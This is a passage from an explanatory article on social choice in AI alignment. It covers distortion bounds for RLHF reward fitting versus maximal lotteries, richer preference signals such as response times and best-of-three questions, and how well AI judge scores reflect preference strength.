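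The cause is the curve that turns utility gaps into win probabilities. With η = 10, a gap of 1 is ten times as large as a gap of 0.1 but moves the win probability only about twice as far from one half, so strong preferences count for too little. If the curve were replaced by a straight line, such as P(A ≻ B) = 1/2 + (u(A) − u(B))/2, the pooled win probability would be one half plus half the average utility gap. In the 60–40 example, A would win 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0 = 33 percent of the judgements, and we could calculate the correct average gap of −0.34 from that percentage. Halpern and colleagues point out that with anything other than a straight line, two populations can have the same win probabilities but different average welfare.

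Asking each person about the same outputs many times would solve this problem, but asking more people would not. With repeated answers from each person, we could estimate each person's utility gaps separately and then average them.

### How much welfare a method can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how large the loss can be. A method's distortion is the highest achievable average welfare divided by the average welfare of what the method chooses, for the population that makes this ratio largest. A method with a distortion of 1 always achieves the maximum, while one with a distortion of 5 may achieve only a fifth of it.

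The population in which a minority loves B gives a lower limit for every method that uses one comparison per person. All the comparisons are coin tosses, so no method can do better than guess which output is special. With many outputs the guess is almost certainly wrong, and average welfare is 0.068 instead of 0.316, a ratio of 4.6. If we make the majority's preferences even weaker and adjust the size of the groups to keep every pair at 50–50, the ratio rises towards

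(η/2) × (1 + e^(−η))/(1 − e^(−η)),

which is 5.0 for η = 10 and close to η/2 whenever η is large.

Maximal lotteries, which no single output beats on average, match this limit exactly. The proof replaces the curve with straight lines. Let L be the curve's slope at a gap of zero and ℓ its average slope between gaps of 0 and 1. Because the curve flattens, ℓ is smaller than L, and for every person

P(A ≻ B) − 1/2 ≤ L·u(A) − ℓ·u(B).

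This still holds after averaging over people, with average utilities on the right. If A is drawn from the maximal lottery and B is the output with the highest average welfare, A beats B at least half the time, so the left side is at least zero. The lottery's average welfare is therefore at least ℓ/L times the best possible, and L/ℓ equals the expression above.

Reward fitting does worse than maximal lotteries. Without a penalty for moving away from the original model, training on fitted scores selects the Borda winner. Gölz and colleagues show that the Borda winner's distortion is at least about η when η is large. The proof of the upper limit uses the straight-line argument twice, so the limit is the square of the limit for maximal lotteries and grows like η².

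| η | Chance of picking an output that is better by 0.1 | Distortion of maximal lotteries | Upper limit for reward fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 55% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 62% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 73% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The guarantees get worse as people choose more reliably, because a person who always picks the better output, however small the difference, reveals nothing about how much better it is.

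The same lower limit can apply even when each person makes two or more comparisons and a method can look at how one person's answers fit together. Gölz and colleagues prove this for any method that rarely chooses an output that loses to all the others. If the minority that loves B is very slightly smaller, B narrowly loses to every other output while still having by far the highest average welfare. Most voting rules would reject B, and most people would consider that a good feature of those rules.

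Reward fitting can do much worse when developers limit how far training can move a model from its starting point, as they usually do. Gölz and colleagues construct a case in which raters almost always compare A or B with a third output, C, that the starting model almost never produces. Most people love C, like A a little and get nothing from B, while a tiny minority loves B. Because A and B both nearly always lose to C, a few wins from the minority give B a higher fitted score than A. The limit keeps the model from producing C, so training moves it towards B, and the loss grows exponentially with η. Nash learning, which trains a model towards a maximal lottery, keeps its guarantee of about η/2 under the same limit. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues respond to the exponential result with a finer analysis of RLHF with clipped rewards, and in the subtitle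 they call RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner".

Real losses may be far below the worst case. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees as utilities. They simulated one comparison per person with no noise, a case in which the theory gives no guarantee. They then calculated the distortion for six overlapping groups, such as coffee experts and people with children. They did the same with AI-generated ratings of six answers to "Why is the sky blue?"

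| Method | Coffee, worst-served group | Answers, worst-served group |
|---|---|---|
| Each option equally likely | 1.12 | 1.74 |
| One lottery for everyone (Nash learning) | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Lottery that depends on a person's groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |

The coffee results are a mild test, since even choosing at random lost little. The last row shows the more important result, that knowing who prefers which output can make up for not knowing how strongly they prefer it. Brodkey and colleagues prove that when the members of a group share a favourite output and the method may choose it, the group's distortion approaches 1 as the data grow.

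### Cheaper evidence of strength

Asking each person a second question can reveal information that asking more people can't. In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of an output's features, and prove that two comparisons per person, on pairs chosen by the developer, are enough to recover the whole distribution of weights in the population. The developer could then consider inequality in utility as well as the average. Halpern and colleagues give an example in which one response has a utility of 2 for everyone, while another has a utility of 3 for half the people and 1 for the rest. Many would prefer the first even though the averages are equal, but one comparison per person can't distinguish such cases.

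Ge and colleagues also prove that one comparison per person is enough to maximise average welfare. If the two outputs differ in a random direction, the direction from the rejected output to the chosen one matches, on average, the direction of the person's weights, so averaging over everyone gives the average weights. This doesn't contradict the distortion results, because the model assumes that everyone's weight vector has the same length, so nobody can care less than others about everything. That assumption already fixes how to compare the strength of different people's preferences. The developer must also be able to find, for any direction, two outputs that differ in that direction.

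Under the same assumptions, a single graded comparison, in which the rater says whether she strongly prefers one output, can replace the two ordinary ones. Many preference data sets already include this question. Letting raters declare ties also helps. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines how a forced choice can make indifference look like a lasting difference between people.

Another small change is to ask for the best of three outputs. In the population where a minority loves B, every pair splits 50–50. Suppose people choose among B and two other outputs by the natural extension of the same noisy rule, with probabilities proportional to e^(ηu). B then gets about 42 percent of the choices and the others get 29 percent each, so three-way choices distinguish B from the others even though pairwise choices don't. But an output can also do well because it divides people. If half the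 population loved B and the other half disliked it just as strongly, B would get about 50 percent, though it would be no better than the others on average. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that, when utilities follow a joint normal distribution, it's impossible to learn from pairwise choices which outputs tend to appeal to the same people, and it argues for best-of-three questions.

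Response times cost the rater no extra effort at all. In the drift-diffusion model from psychology, a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold for one option. A larger utility gap makes the evidence build up faster, so strong preferences produce quicker choices. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) notes that the model reduces to the usual logistic choice model if we ignore the times. For one person, the utility gap is proportional to

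(2P − 1)/T,

where P is the probability of choosing the better output and T is the average time taken.

In the same population, with η = 10, the people who love B would decide about 4.6 times as fast as the others. Across the whole population, judgements in favour of A would take about twice as long as those in favour of B. The votes are evenly split, but the difference in times shows that those who prefer B care more. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses this idea to estimate average utility when raters differ. *Time will tell* (2018) shows that response times can reveal preferences even without assuming how the noise is distributed, and *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) uses them to train reward models from fewer questions.

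When raters compare texts, they spend much of their time reading. A rater may take longer because the answers are long, she reads slowly or someone interrupted her. *ResponseRank* (2025) reviews evidence that response times often correlate with the utility gaps learned from choices, but warns that the relationship is complicated. Response times are probably most useful for comparing one rater's decisions on texts of similar length.

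### Do an AI judge's scores measure strength?

An AI judge can easily give an answer a numerical score, but the differences between scores may mean little. In *From Scores to Signs*, Sood (2026) compared scores from GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, with those from GPT-5 on 480 answers. The correlation was only 0.39, and the small model gave 61 percent of the answers exactly 0.85 out of 1. When the small model scored two answers differently, GPT-5 agreed about which was better 73.6 percent of the time. Sood concludes that such a judge is more useful for comparing answers than for measuring their quality.

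Even the comparisons were less reliable when the answers were close. For 49 pairs of answers to the same prompt, the small judge gave equal scores to 23 and was right on 22 of the other 26. It was right on all 18 pairs that involved a model variant labelled "unhelpful", but on only four of the remaining eight. A developer choosing among several good answers from one model faces pairs like those eight. Stronger judges should do better, but GPT-5's own judgments were treated as correct here, so we can't tell from this study how well GPT-5's scores measure human preferences.

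The probabilities a judge assigns to the possible scores contain more detail than the most likely score alone. Two answers may both have 5 as their most likely score but have probability-weighted averages of 3.84 and 3.31. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that the average predicted human preferences better than the most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons. Much of the gain came from breaking ties. GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17 percent of pairs, and in those pairs the answer with the higher average was the right one 72 percent of the time.

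Asking the judge to reason first made its probabilities more concentrated. When GPT-4o scored answers separately, the typical spread of its scores fell from about 10 percent of the scale to 4 percent. When judges gave scores, using the average worked better without reasoning in 30 of 40 cases. The judges were GPT-4o and three models with seven or eight billion parameters, so these results may not hold for current reasoning models. Still, they show that a judge's apparent certainty can depend on how we ask, even when it judges the same answers.

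These probabilities may also measure how many people prefer an answer rather than how strongly they prefer it. Wang and colleagues tested them partly against the share of human raters who preferred each answer. A judge that did perfectly on this test would report the share of people who prefer A, which is the pooled win probability and omits the same information. As with a fitted score gap, a probability of 0.95 could reflect a large difference or a small one that is easy to see.

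A developer could check whether a judge's scores measure strength or confidence by choosing pairs in which the two should differ. In one pair, the answers might be identical except for a glaring typo. In another, one answer might contain a dangerous medical error that is hard to verify. The judge should be more confident about the typo but consider the medical error more important. If its scores differ more in the typo pair, they are measuring confidence.

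Asking about importance directly may work better, as Whitfill and Slocum did when they had Claude 3.7 Sonnet weight their held-out pairs. With Claude's weights, the model trained on human payments did 3 points better than the one trained on directions. With the payments themselves as weights, it did 4 points better. This suggests that Claude and the raters partly agreed about what mattered, though comparing the two sets of weights directly would give much stronger evidence.
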